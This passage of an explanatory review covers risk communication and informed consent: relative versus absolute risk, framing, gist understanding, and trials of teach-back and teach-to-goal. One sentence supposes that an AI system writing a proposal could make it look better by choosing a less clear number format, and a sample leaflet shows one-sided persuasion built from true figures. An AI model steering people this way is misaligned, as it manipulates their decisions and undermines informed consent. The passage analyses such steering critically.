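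Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues found strong support for using icon arrays and constant denominators, and for avoiding "1 in x" formats, relative risks, and words such as "unlikely" in place of numbers. None of their evidence contradicted the 2021 advice, though support for some of it was thin. Zikmund-Fisher had helped lead the 2021 review, so the check was not fully independent, but it used a systematic search, whereas the 2021 experts chose which studies to discuss.

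### Relative and absolute risk

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* describes an osteoporosis drug that lowers the share of people who break a hip within three years from 10% to 5%. There are three common ways to state this:

- the drug cuts the risk by 50% (relative risk reduction);
- the drug lowers the risk by 5 percentage points (absolute risk reduction);
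- 20 people have to take the drug for one of them to avoid a fracture (number needed to treat).

A relative risk reduction, like a risk ratio, leaves out the starting risk. A drug that halved a risk of 2 in 10,000 would benefit only one of every 10,000 people who took it.

The 2011 Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues included 35 studies with 83 comparisons between formats. For diagnostic and screening tests, people understood natural frequencies better than percentages, with a standardized mean difference of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.93). The results for treatments are below, where a positive number means that the format named first scored higher.

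| Comparison | Understanding | How large the effect seemed | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative vs. absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative reduction vs. number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute reduction vs. number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

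The first row matters most for informed approval. People understood relative and absolute figures about equally well on average, but found the relative figures clearly more persuasive. A comprehension check could therefore show no difference between two groups even though the format had made one group more inclined to take the drug. However, the interval for understanding is wide enough to include a moderate difference in either direction.

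Health professionals were as susceptible as patients, so a doctor explaining the drug may have an inflated view of it from the same kind of figure. Akl and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate-quality, partly because no study had measured what people went on to do.

Later work supports the finding on persuasion. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 101 studies and found strong evidence that treatments seem more effective when readers see relative differences. Pictures that leave out the unaffected people have the same effect. Both formats also make people more likely to say they would act, as do anecdotes and information about other people's choices.

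There is less evidence about real decisions. *Medicines and society* (2025) cites research in which patients were often less likely to accept preventive medicines when they saw the benefits in absolute terms. But Ancker, Benda and colleagues concluded in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that the evidence on changing how people perceive a risk is far stronger than the evidence on changing their behavior.

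### Steering a choice with true numbers

A writer who wants a particular answer can get a long way without stating anything false. Suppose that the osteoporosis drug also raised the risk of stomach bleeding from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 (an invented harm). Two leaflets could describe it like this:

| The facts | A leaflet that favors the drug | A leaflet that opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures fall from 10 to 5 in 100 | The drug halves the risk of hip fracture | 95 of 100 people who take the drug avoid no fracture by doing so |
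| Stomach bleeding rises from 1 to 2 in 100 | 98 of 100 people who take the drug have no bleeding | The drug doubles the risk of stomach bleeding |

Each leaflet emphasizes one outcome with a relative figure and plays down the other with an absolute one. A quiz would not expose the problem, because a reader could answer every question correctly and still come away with a lopsided view. The main safeguard is to give benefits and harms in the same format, with the same denominator and time period. A table showing both rates for each outcome (10 and 5 for fractures, 1 and 2 for bleeding) would let readers compare the five people who benefit with the one who is harmed.

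Describing the same result as a gain or a loss can also affect readers' feelings and understanding. For example, "90 of 100 people survive" and "10 of 100 people die" describe the same result. In a study by Perneger and Agoritsas, people were better at picking the more effective treatment when they saw death rates, with or without survival rates, than when they saw survival rates alone. An earlier version of the decision aid standards, listed in *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials*, called for showing both rates.

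Consistent formats reduce how much the wording of a risk steers readers, but can't eliminate it. Benda and colleagues found moderate evidence that people worry less about a side effect when they read that it affects 3 more people in 100, on top of a baseline of 10, than when they read "13 in 100" beside "10 in 100". Both versions give absolute risks and are complete and fair, so there may be no neutral way to state the risk.

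Formats can also change how good a medical test seems. The 2025 trial *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* showed 329 people information about a test for an infection in two formats. One used natural frequencies, and the other used odds and likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio shows how much more often a result occurs in infected people than in uninfected people. Participants found the likelihood ratios harder to understand, but rated the test as more accurate when they saw that format. A surgeon, drug company or AI system writing a proposal could therefore make it more attractive by choosing the less clear format.

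### Gist and verbatim understanding

The psychologist Valerie Reyna distinguishes verbatim understanding, a grasp of the exact words or numbers, from gist, a grasp of their basic meaning. For example, "this operation causes a stroke in 3 of 1,000 patients" is verbatim, and "a stroke is possible but rare" is gist. In her theory, people form both at once, but the exact figures fade from memory sooner, and most adults rely mainly on gist when they decide.

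Whether a patient passes a test can depend on whether it covers the exact numbers or their general meaning. A month after her appointment, a patient may have forgotten that the risk of a stroke was "3 in 1,000" but still know that a stroke is rare. She would fail a question about the number but pass one about whether the harm was rare or common. Another patient might repeat the number correctly without knowing whether it was high or low, or whether the other operation was safer.

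The main reason to test gist is that a patient can remember a risk figure without knowing what it means. Bonner and colleagues argue that numbers are only as useful as the meaning patients can draw from them, and that even a patient who is good with numbers may not know whether an unfamiliar 9% risk is good or bad. The exact figure may also make no difference to the choice. A patient who would accept any stroke risk below 1 in 100 would make the same choice whether she remembered 3 in 1,000 or 5 in 1,000.

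Gist questions can also be the stricter test. The breast surgery questionnaire marks a woman correct if she answers that the risk of recurrence is 8 in 100 for both operations, but asking her which operation carries the higher risk would show that she doesn't know the risks differ. Tests of gist would still find poor understanding. Many of the patients surveyed by Sepucha and colleagues didn't know the gist fact that women live equally long after either operation.

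Counting gist as enough is a problem because words like "rare" are vague. "Rare" could describe a harm that affects 3 in 1,000 people or one that affects 3 in 100,000, and a patient weighing the harm against a small benefit needs to know which. Bonner and colleagues cite a systematic review in which patients understood risks more accurately from numbers than from words, although some preferred the words.

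A person can also get the gist right through faulty reasoning. In the first experiment by Sirota and colleagues, 1% of people had diabetes, and the chance of diabetes after a positive genetic test was 1.9%. People who saw natural frequencies typically missed the answer by only about one percentage point, so lenient marking would have counted many of their answers as correct. But in the group with the older wording, 70 of the 82 wrong answers between 1% and 2% repeated the base rate and ignored the test result. In a later experiment, the base rate was again 1%, but the correct answer was 29%. With the same kind of wording, the typical answer was wrong by 28 percentage points, as expected if people were still repeating the base rate.

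Giving patients the gist directly has risks too. Bonner and colleagues report that labels such as "abnormal" change how people see a test result more than the numbers alone do. Labels can also help people understand how uncertain a result is but still lead them to choices that don't fit their values. Explaining how to judge a difference may be safer. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, women read that a millimeter matters during surgery but not when comparing two people's heights. They became better at recognizing that two similar probabilities were about equal, but adding a bar chart had no effect.

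Knowing the gist of a risk is therefore enough when every number consistent with it would lead the patient to the same choice. A fair test would check whether she knows which option carries the greater risk and roughly how large that risk is, using bounds such as "fewer than 1 in 100" instead of "rare". It would require a more exact figure only when the benefit and harm are so close that the added precision could change her decision.

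## Trials of teach-back

Even a clear table of risks will leave some patients with the wrong idea, and the clinician who hands it over usually can't tell which ones. Teach-back is a way to find out. In *Tool: Teach-Back*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) presents it as a check on how clearly the clinician has explained something, and recommends it over asking "Do you understand?" because patients often say yes when they don't.

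### The loop, step by step

In teach-back, the clinician explains something and asks the patient to restate it in her own words. If she gets anything wrong or leaves anything out, the clinician explains that part differently and asks again. The review *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* adds an opening "framing statement", which makes clear that the aim is good communication and may spare the patient some embarrassment.

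Suppose a nurse has told the woman with early breast cancer that women live equally long after either operation. The nurse might then begin teach-back by saying, "I want to be sure I explained this well. How would you describe the two operations to your sister?" The woman replies that a lumpectomy would let her keep her breast, but a mastectomy would give her a better chance of surviving.

The nurse tells the woman that the first half of her answer is right. Repeating the original sentence about survival would probably fail again, so the nurse uses counts instead and says, "Picture 100 women who have a lumpectomy and radiation, and 100 who have a mastectomy. Ten years later, about the same number in each group are alive." Then she asks, "What would a mastectomy change for you, and what would stay the same?" This time the woman answers that she would lose the breast and might avoid radiation,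 but wouldn't live any longer.

Without that last question, the nurse would not know whether her correction had worked. The wording also helps, because it makes the patient connect the fact about survival with her own choice. To check a practical skill, such as measuring a dose of medicine, clinicians ask the patient to demonstrate it instead, which they call show-back.

### Why the loop might help

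One proposed mechanism for teach-back is retrieval practice. In memory experiments, people who practice recalling material generally remember it longer than people who study it again. If this is how teach-back works, its benefits should still appear in tests days or weeks later. But restating something a minute after hearing it is a weak form of practice, because the information is still easy to recall.

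Teach-back also exposes errors, so the clinician can focus on what the patient got wrong. This should help most when many patients misunderstand, and very little when the first explanation was good enough. But teach-back only catches errors that patients voice. A woman who doesn't mention radiation may have forgotten it, or may think it too obvious to repeat.

Finally, teach-back gives the clinician feedback. A nurse who hears the same mistake from three patients in a row may change how she explains the point to the fourth. If she also treats patients in a trial's comparison group, they may hear the clearer explanation too, and the trial could then underestimate the benefit of teach-back.

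Researchers rarely collect the data needed to separate these mechanisms. In the hospital project *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs*, doctors corrected patients' misunderstandings during teach-back, and immediate recall improved. The team didn't study how much the doctors had corrected. Patients also received a one-page plain-language summary, which could explain much of the improvement.

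### Two reviews with different verdicts

In the most favorable summary of the evidence, *Teach-back*, Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020) judged the method effective in 19 of 20 studies. But a newer meta-analysis of randomized trials with adult patients and care partners found no consistent effect on knowledge (Vick and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, as reported by Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026, in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*). Self-efficacy (people's confidence that they can manage their care) and adherence to recommended health behaviors did improve. The certainty of the evidence was low to very low, and results differed widely between trials.

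The two reviews cover different kinds of study. Talevski and colleagues reviewed 20 studies, only nine of which were randomized trials. The 19 successes include improvements in happiness, anxiety, satisfaction and hospital readmissions. Six studies had knowledge or comprehension as a main outcome, and only two of those were randomized.

In one Iranian study, for example, 50 women with breast cancer filled in a happiness questionnaire. Those who had attended a self-care course with teach-back averaged 62.9, against 29.8 in the control group. But they had also spent 12 to 22 hours with the researcher over 8 to 11 sessions, and that much attention could lift someone's mood whatever the teaching method. The study counts as a success for teach-back, but it gives no reason to think that restating information improves understanding.

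Counting also gives every study one vote, whatever its size. Imagine that five trials with 50 people each find a 15-point gain in knowledge, and one trial with 1,000 people finds none. Five of the six trials, or 83%, are positive. Weighting each result by the number of people gives a much smaller average:

(5 × 50 × 15 + 1,000 × 0) / 1,250 = 3 points

Real meta-analyses use more complicated weights but also give precise results more influence. Publication bias inflates a count of successes and can also distort a pooled average.

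Studies that measure many outcomes create another problem. If a method has no effect and researchers test it on ten unrelated outcomes, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will favor it by the usual standard of statistical significance. A reviewer who counts any favorable outcome as a success will then record a benefit that doesn't exist.

Talevski and colleagues counted the results of one trial at an Australian telephone health service generously. In *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back* (Morony and colleagues, 2018), groups switched from usual care to teach-back at different times, in random order. The trial found no main effects of teach-back on the secondary outcomes, which included callers' confidence in managing their problem. Among callers with inadequate health literacy (difficulty understanding and using health information), the odds of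 a better confidence rating were 2.44 times as high with teach-back, but the confidence interval ran from 1.00 to 5.98 and the p-value was 0.06. Talevski and colleagues' table lists this result as an improvement without mentioning that it applies only to a subgroup.

A pooled average can combine a two-minute check at discharge with a 20-hour course, and poor results from other staff can mask good results from well-trained staff. "No consistent effect" therefore doesn't mean that teach-back never raises knowledge. But a review restricted to randomized trials is better evidence of whether it usually does than a count that includes happiness scores.

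The gains that Vick and colleagues did find are less useful for judging whether approval is informed. Self-efficacy is self-reported, so, like felt understanding, it can rise without any gain in knowledge, and such a rise could make someone readier to accept a bad proposal. Adherence to a clinician's recommendation is valuable when the recommendation is sound, but it doesn't show that the patient would have spotted an unsound one.

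### Recall on the day and weeks later

The best evidence that teach-back itself improves understanding comes from an emergency department trial by Griffey and colleagues (2015), which Talevski and colleagues rated as strong. Nurses gave ordinary discharge instructions to 408 patients with low health literacy and added teach-back for 212 of them. Those 212 patients better understood their medicines (p < 0.02), how to look after themselves (p < 0.03) and what follow-up they needed (p < 0.001). Because the nurses added teach-back to ordinary instructions, the trial isolates its effect better than most.

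The p-values show that chance is an unlikely explanation, but not how much more the patients understood. Satisfaction was the same in both groups. Talevski and colleagues also list comprehension among the outcomes that did not differ, by which they probably mean an overall or self-rated measure. If it was self-rated, the patients who understood more did not rate their understanding higher.

Slater and colleagues (2017) found that emergency patients recalled 82.1% of their discharge information with teach-back and 70.0% without it. This 12-point gain is almost the same as the average gain from decision aids, but it started from a higher level, so it closed about 40% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 27% for the aids. However, the evidence is much weaker than for decision aids, because the study had only 209 patients and did not randomize them, so the two groups may have differed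 in other ways.

Such gains may not last. Kandula and colleagues (2011) gave 171 people with type 2 diabetes an educational program, followed by teach-back for 58 of them. Immediately afterward, the teach-back group remembered more, but two weeks later it had no advantage. Teach-back may have corrected errors on the spot without strengthening memory much. The study was not randomized either, and Talevski and colleagues rated it weak.

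By contrast, a randomized trial by Negarandeh and colleagues (2013) tested 83 people with type 2 diabetes six weeks after the teaching and found higher knowledge scores and better adherence to medication and diet with teach-back (p < 0.001). *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, cites another study in which people with heart failure retained more but returned to the hospital within 30 days about as often.

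The benefit can therefore last for weeks, but researchers haven't established how often it does, because only a few of the studies that Talevski and colleagues reviewed tested knowledge weeks later. A patient who signs a consent form ten minutes after teach-back may only need to understand the information until she signs. She needs to remember it for longer if she has a week to change her mind or must recognize a complication at home.

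A recent Chinese study tested patients later, but its design makes the result hard to interpret. *The impact of nursing intervention based on teach-back method on self-management behavior* (Zeng, Li and Liu, 2026) is a retrospective study of 210 people who had surgery for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Eight weeks after surgery, 58 of 105 patients in the teach-back group (55%) had fully mastered the health information, compared with 42 of 105 (40%) under routine care. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference is 2 to 29 points.

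Zeng and colleagues compared patients from two periods instead of randomizing them. Everyone treated from March 2021 to February 2022 received routine care, and everyone treated over the following 13 months received teach-back as well. Anything else that changed at the hospital could have affected the result. The teach-back patients also received new brochures and dealt with a team of six specially trained nurses.

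The study's main figure, a "mastery rate" of 96% against 89%, is less informative than the figures for full mastery because it includes everyone who scored at least 20 out of 42, which is less than half the points. The nurses waited one or two days before asking patients to describe what they had learned, which is promising because the delay makes recall harder and should be better practice for memory than immediate restatement. However, the study can't show whether the delay made a difference.

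### Teach-back for parents who give medicine at home

Measuring a child's dose of medicine is a good test of teach-back because researchers can watch parents do it. Şenol and colleagues found nine randomized trials with 1,299 participants, mostly parents. They rated the certainty of evidence as moderate for accurate and safe dosing and low for knowledge of medicines. They did not pool the results because no two trials were similar enough.

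The three trials on medicines tested teach-back together with other measures. Yin and colleagues (2008) combined it with plain language, picture-based instructions, a demonstration and a standard dosing tool. Li and colleagues (2020) added a simplified handout and a syringe, and Carroll and colleagues (2024) added picture-based instructions and had parents demonstrate the dose. The comparison groups received standard care or counseling.

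| Trial | Outcome | With the package | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Dose of a daily medicine wrong by more than 20% | 5.4% | 47.8% |
| Yin and colleagues | Dose of an as-needed medicine wrong by more than 20% | 15.6% | 40.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Knew a safe dose two to three days later | 71% | 45% |
| Carroll and colleagues | Any dosing error at home | 30.4% | 54.2% |
| Carroll and colleagues | Reported the correct dose | 93.4% | 79.7% |
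| Carroll and colleagues | Named at least two side effects | 78.9% | 18.8% |

These differences are large, and the dosing results don't depend on parents' opinions of how well they understood. Still, almost a third of the parents who got the full package in Carroll and colleagues' trial made some error. Most of those errors must have been small. The average error was 1.0% of the dose with the package and 3.3% without it. If parents who measured correctly count as zero, those who made a mistake were off by an average of about 3% with the package and 6% without it. Yin and colleagues counted only errors above 20%, so their result probably matters more for safety.

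The knowledge results are less certain. Carroll and colleagues found no significant difference in whether parents knew the drug's name, what it was for, how often to give it or how to store it. Şenol and colleagues point out that parents filled in the survey themselves and may have looked at the teaching materials. The large gap on side effects may be partly because one group had a sheet listing them.

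Li and colleagues reached only 35 of the 66 parents who had received the teach-back package and 62 of the 83 who had not. Among the parents they reached, 71% of those who had received the package knew a safe dose, compared with 45% of those who had not. If none of the missing parents knew a safe dose, those figures would fall to 38% and 34%. That assumption is harsh, but it shows how much the finding depends on the parents who didn't answer.

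Şenol and colleagues made 14 risk-of-bias assessments across the nine trials and rated the risk as low in none of them. Their certainty ratings apply to the whole packages, so "moderate certainty" for dosing doesn't mean moderate certainty that asking parents to restate the instructions reduced errors.

The largest of the nine trials, by Eakin and colleagues (2020), enrolled 398 preschool children with asthma and shows how small a part teach-back can play in a program. Families in the program had 64% lower odds of a hospital stay for asthma, but they also received home visits and supportive phone calls. The main report's title and abstract do not mention teach-back, so Şenol and colleagues had to find it in the trial protocol.

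### What teach-back adds to a good explanation

To isolate the effect of teach-back, researchers have to give both groups the same explanation and use teach-back with only one. Chen, Wright and colleagues did this in 2018 with 85 parents and other caregivers of children aged one to six, who were asked to put the right amount of fluoride toothpaste on a brush for the child's age. Everyone received counseling with a visual aid, and 43 also went through teach-back.

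After seeing the visual aid, caregivers came closer to the ideal amount (p = 0.008). Those who also had teach-back came slightly closer than the rest, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.40), so most of the improvement seems to have come from the visual aid.

The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from teach-back. With groups of this size, a p-value of 0.40 corresponds to a standardized difference of roughly 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.6. The top of that range is a larger effect than a 10-point gain on the breast surgery knowledge test. But teach-back alone probably did not have a very large effect, like those that whole packages had on dosing errors.

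The task also left few misunderstandings for teach-back to find, because a caregiver who has just seen a picture of the right amount can copy it. The fact that women live equally long after either operation is harder to grasp, because it conflicts with what many patients already believe and can't be copied from a picture. Teach-back should be more useful for that kind of point, since it is a method for finding errors. The toothpaste trial is therefore good evidence about simple instructions but weaker evidence about medical choices.

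Other comparisons with active teaching have also found little benefit from teach-back. Schade and colleagues (2026) taught oral hygiene to 78 preschool children and their caregivers in rural Brazil, either in the standard way or with teach-back. A week later, the teach-back group had less visible plaque only within one psychological subgroup of caregivers. Subgroup findings like this often fail to replicate.

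Zelhagh and colleagues (2026) divided 60 children with type 1 diabetes and their mothers among teach-back, multimedia lessons and routine education. Average self-care scores reached 59 with teach-back and 34 with routine education. The teach-back group averaged only 1.6 points more than the multimedia group (p = 0.277), so the two methods seemed to help about equally.

Even that result needs caution. In both groups, average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over several months, fell from about 8.5% to 5.6%, a level typical of people without diabetes. Şenol and colleagues considered the drop unusually large for brief teaching and could not explain it from the trial report.

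Kandula and colleagues' diabetes study also gave both groups the same education, and its teach-back advantage had disappeared after two weeks. Griffey and colleagues' emergency department trial is the main exception to this pattern. Its patients had low health literacy, and emergency patients are often in pain or tired, so the first explanation probably left many more errors to correct than a picture of toothpaste did. Teach-back may be most useful where ordinary explanations fail most often, but researchers would need to test the same method on both easy and difficult material to confirm this.

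### Whether clinicians complete the loop

When a trial of teach-back finds no effect, readers need to know whether the method failed or staff did not carry it out in full. Rosa and colleagues found that the main weakness of the heart studies was incomplete reporting of how staff prepared for teach-back, how they delivered it and how closely they followed the method. *Definitions and use of the teach-back method in healthcare consultations with patients* (2021), a review by Shersher and colleagues, calls for a standard definition because different teams use the name for different procedures.

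A second round of teach-back can matter a good deal. Press and colleagues (2011) used teach-back to show 42 hospital patients with lung disease how to use an inhaler. After one round, 86% used it correctly and about six patients still didn't. After a second round, all of them used it correctly. The study had no comparison group, and it checked a physical skill right after teaching it, so it doesn't show that repetition would produce perfect understanding of a difficult choice.

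Outside studies, clinicians use teach-back inconsistently, even though bodies such as the American Heart Association recommend it. Talevski and colleagues suggest that the reasons may include lack of time, limited support from senior staff and clinicians' doubts about their own skill. Another reason is awkwardness. *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice* draws on interviews with 18 health professionals and four managers, and on observations of staff using the method with patients. Some felt insecure because it seemed unnatural. They felt encouraged to continue when a patient's answer revealed something unexpected, and were less likely to continue after discouraging encounters.

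Patients don't always welcome teach-back. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* found that it improved comprehension and recall in seven studies but lowered satisfaction, and patients in one study called it "condescending". Griffey and colleagues found no drop in satisfaction. It may help if clinicians say they are checking how well they explained things, but a patient who has understood everything may still dislike having to prove it.

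Shersher and colleagues found that training improves clinicians' view of teach-back and leads them to use it more. But a hospital that trains its staff may not get the results researchers report, because in eight of the 20 studies that Talevski and colleagues reviewed, the teaching was done by research staff who had no other patients waiting.

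## Consent studies that test, correct and repeat

In teach-back, the clinician decides when a patient has understood well enough. Teach-to-goal replaces that decision with a rule that the person can't go ahead until every answer is right. Researchers often use teach-to-goal when enrolling people in studies, and much of the evidence on it comes from this use.

### How many attempts people needed

In *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients*, Sudore, Landefeld and colleagues (2006) used teach-to-goal to enroll 204 people aged 50 or over in a trial of advance directive forms. People use these forms to record the medical care they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Staff read out a consent form written at a sixth-grade level (age 11 or 12), asked seven questions, and repeated the process with anyone who got one wrong.

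Only 28% of people answered all seven questions correctly on the first pass, and another 52% did so on the second. The remaining 20% needed at least a third pass, including about 2% who never got them all right.

*“Teach-to-Goal” to Better Assess Informed Consent Comprehension among Incarcerated Clinical Research Participants* (Ahalt, Sudore and colleagues, 2017) reported similar figures from a health study of older people in jail. Many people in jail have had little schooling, and mental illness and brain injuries are common. The older ones may also have early dementia, which staff can easily miss in a scripted conversation. The researchers read the consent form aloud without a time limit, asked nine questions and allowed three attempts.

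| | Sudore and colleagues | Ahalt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 204 patients, average age 61 | 129 people in jail, average age 59 |
| Reading level of the form | Sixth grade | Fifth grade |
| Questions | 7 | 9 |
| All right on the first attempt | 28% | 46% |
| All right on the second | 52% | 44% |
| All right on a later attempt | 18% | 7% |
| Never all right | 2% | 3% |

A first-pass rate of 28% sounds worse than it is, because one wrong answer out of seven counts as a failure. If the questions were equally hard and a person's answers were independent of one another, that rate would correspond to an average knowledge score of about 83:

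0.28^(1/7) ≈ 0.83

The same calculation gives about 92 for the jail study. The true averages were probably lower, since mistakes tend to cluster in the same people. Still, many of those who failed the first attempt may have missed only one or two points. That would help explain why 72% of those who failed in the 2006 study, and 81% in the jail study, passed on the second attempt.

In the 2006 study, 40% of participants had limited literacy, defined as a score below 23 out of 36 on a short test of health literacy. After statistical adjustment, people with lower literacy needed more passes (p = 0.04), and so did Black participants (p = 0.03). People whose first language wasn't English also needed more, but that difference was no longer significant after adjustment.

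Sudore and colleagues call literacy and minority status "important determinants" of understanding, a stronger claim than a descriptive study can support. Black participants may have had worse schooling than their literacy scores captured, or less trust in the staff, and the data can't separate these explanations. The link with literacy has more support. Kripalani, Bengtzen and colleagues (2008), in *Clinical Research in Low-Literacy Populations*, asked people joining a clinical trial to teach back eight key points. About 40% got all eight right on the first attempt, and people with higher literacy did much better.

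Few studies have tested ways of helping people with low literacy give consent. Reviewers who searched the literature up to November 2011 found only six, with 1,620 participants, and only one was randomized. Comprehension was highest in the two studies that used teach-back or teach-to-goal, and lowest in the two that simplified the wording of the form. That ranking partly reflects how the methods work. Staff using teach-to-goal continue until the answers are right, which ensures a high final score, whereas simplifying a form doesn't include correcting and retesting people.

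Neither the 2006 study nor the jail study had a control group, which is the main weakness of both. Without one, nobody can tell how many people would have reached seven right answers if staff had read the form aloud twice and corrected no one. PubMed, the US index of medical papers, lists the 2006 paper as a randomized controlled trial, but that is probably because its participants were joining one.

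### Trials with a comparison group

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) describes a controlled test of repeated quizzing that Taub and colleagues ran in 1983 with 100 elderly volunteers. One group repeated a quiz up to three times if they got anything wrong, and averaged 89%, compared with 69% in the other group (p < 0.01). The 20-point gain closed about 65% of the gap to a perfect score, far more than decision aids do on average, but some of it may come from practice with the quiz questions.

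Eyler and colleagues (2004) had less certain results among patients with a mental illness. Staff stopped to ask scripted questions as they read out the consent information. They gave some patients the answer straight away and waited for others to answer first. These groups averaged 68% and 67% respectively, compared with 57% under standard consent.

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the comparisons involved only 24 and 32 people. If scores varied as much as in the breast surgery survey, the 95% confidence interval for the larger comparison would run from about −6 to 26 points. A trial would need roughly 150 people to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point gain. These trials therefore provide no evidence that the method fails or that patients learned more when they had to answer first.

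Festinger, Dugosh and colleagues (2010), in *Corrected feedback*, did more to separate the effect of correction from that of repetition. Their participants were 135 offenders with substance abuse problems who had already consented to another study. Everyone took a quiz on the consent information two weeks after consenting and again at one, two and three months. Staff corrected the mistakes of one randomly chosen group but not the other's.

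The group that received corrections remembered significantly more about the study's procedures, protections, risks and benefits. Both groups took the same number of quizzes, so practice in answering can't explain the difference. The participants could still have learned the answers to particular questions without understanding the study better.

For consent to treatment, Glaser, Nouri and colleagues (2020), in *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent*, reviewed 52 studies from 2008 to 2018, which tested 60 ways of improving comprehension. They counted how often each kind led to a statistically significant improvement:

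- 23 of 43 methods with no interactive part, such as leaflets and most videos (53%);
- 7 of 9 interactive methods without a comprehension check (78%);
- 8 of 8 interactive methods with teach-back or with a test and feedback (100%).

Glaser and colleagues concluded that methods with these checks appear superior. They could not pool the results because the studies measured comprehension in too many different ways, so the count of significant results doesn't show how much people gained. None of the 52 studies had a low risk of bias, and 44% had a high risk. The same kind of count is much less favorable in Nishimura and colleagues' review of consent to research, where only one of the three comparisons that used a test and feedback, the one by Taub and colleagues, was significant. Sudore co-wrote both the jail report and Glaser and colleagues' review, so the evidence for these methods comes from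 fewer independent teams than the number of papers suggests.

The gains varied widely among the eight successful methods. The table below shows five of the methods, with scores converted to percentages.

| Trial | Check | Score with the check | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues, spinal injections | Patient repeats 12 key points without error | 74 | 55 |
| Gyomber and colleagues, prostate removal | Computer program continues only after a right answer | 78 | 57 |
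| Gordon and colleagues, kidney transplant | Tablet program continues only after a right answer | 67 | 45 |
| Fink and colleagues, four operations | Clinician asks patient to repeat key points and can explain more | 71 | 68 |
| Kesänen and colleagues, spinal surgery | Patient gets a corrected test, then a nurse goes over it by phone | 80 | 57 |

The trial by Fink and colleagues was the largest of the five, with 575 patients, and found by far the smallest gain, three percentage points. It counts as a success because the difference was significant (p = 0.03), but on a test of about 25 questions the gain is less than one extra right answer. Clinicians in that trial could decide for themselves how much to explain after a wrong answer, which may have weakened the effect. The trial was also the closest of the five to what a busy hospital would do.

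Explaining the procedure in another way sometimes works as well as having patients repeat the key points. Bennett and colleagues showed a third group diagrams of the 12 key points without asking them to repeat anything. This group averaged 73, against 74 for the patients who repeated every point. The comparison is weak because the researchers did not assign patients at random, but it fits the toothpaste trial, in which most of the improvement seemed to come from the visual aid.

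Extra time may also explain the gains. The three spoken methods in the review lengthened consultations by an average of 2.3, 2.6 and 21 minutes, and patients spent an average of 47 minutes on the kidney transplant program. In most of the trials, patients in the comparison group did not have an equally long conversation about something other than their mistakes, so these trials can't show how much of the benefit came from the checking.

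### People who passed and still got answers wrong

Patients in Bennett and colleagues' repeat-back group had to score 100% on a check before they could consent. They averaged 74% on a separate multiple-choice test afterward. The kidney transplant patients answered every question in the program correctly, sometimes after a second explanation, and then averaged 67% on a test. The men who used the prostate program averaged 78%.

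These scores are much lower than a perfect pass on the earlier checks would suggest. The later tests may have covered points that the checks left out, and patients may have forgotten some of what they learned. A patient can also repeat "infection is a possible complication" without being able to pick infection out of a list of warning signs. A patient who has passed such a check can still miss a quarter or a third of the questions on a different test about the same procedure.

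The first attempt in a teach-to-goal study is therefore more informative than the final one. The 28% and 46% who got everything right on their first attempts had heard the form read once and had not yet been told which answers were wrong. The final pass rates of 98% and 97% depend on how many chances people had and what staff told them between attempts.

### Guessing and short-term memory

A short quiz is easy to pass by luck. Suppose that a consent form comes with three true/false questions and a person guesses at all of them. The chance that she gets all three right is:

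(1/2)³ = 1/8 = 12.5%

If she may take three such quizzes and needs to pass only one, her chance of passing at least once is:

1 − (7/8)³ = 169/512 ≈ 33%

A third of the people who understood nothing would pass. That figure assumes that every try is a fresh guess, as it would be if staff asked new questions each time. If staff correct people's mistakes and then ask the same three questions, the chances of passing are far higher. The questions are true/false, so someone who learns that "true" was wrong knows that the answer is "false". Anyone who can remember up to three corrections for a minute or two will pass on the second try.

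The woman with breast cancer could pass this way. The nurse reads out the statement "Women live longer after a mastectomy," and the woman says it is true. The nurse explains that survival is about the same after either operation, and a little later reads the same statement. This time the woman says it is false. She may have taken in the explanation and begun to reconsider the operation, or she may only have remembered that her first answer was wrong.

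Longer quizzes are good at screening out people who guess every answer. With seven true/false questions, the chance of getting a perfect score by luck within three independent tries is about 2%. Longer quizzes are much less effective at catching a single gap in someone's knowledge. A person who knows six of the seven answers and guesses the last has a 50% chance of a perfect score on one try and an 87.5% chance within three. If the fact she doesn't know is that she may leave the study at any time, a perfect score doesn't show whether she would feel free to leave.

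Open questions make lucky guesses much rarer, but people can still pass them by repeating the words they heard. Someone who has just been told "a computer decides by chance which drug you get" can say it back and still believe her doctor will choose the best drug for her.

### Teaching people and turning them away

A check can raise average understanding among the people who sign by excluding low scorers, even if nobody learns anything. Suppose 100 people want to join a study, and 80 of them would average 75 on a knowledge test while the other 20 would average 25. The overall average is 65. If staff turn away the 20, the average among those who join rises to 75. That 10-point rise is nearly as large as the average gain from decision aids.

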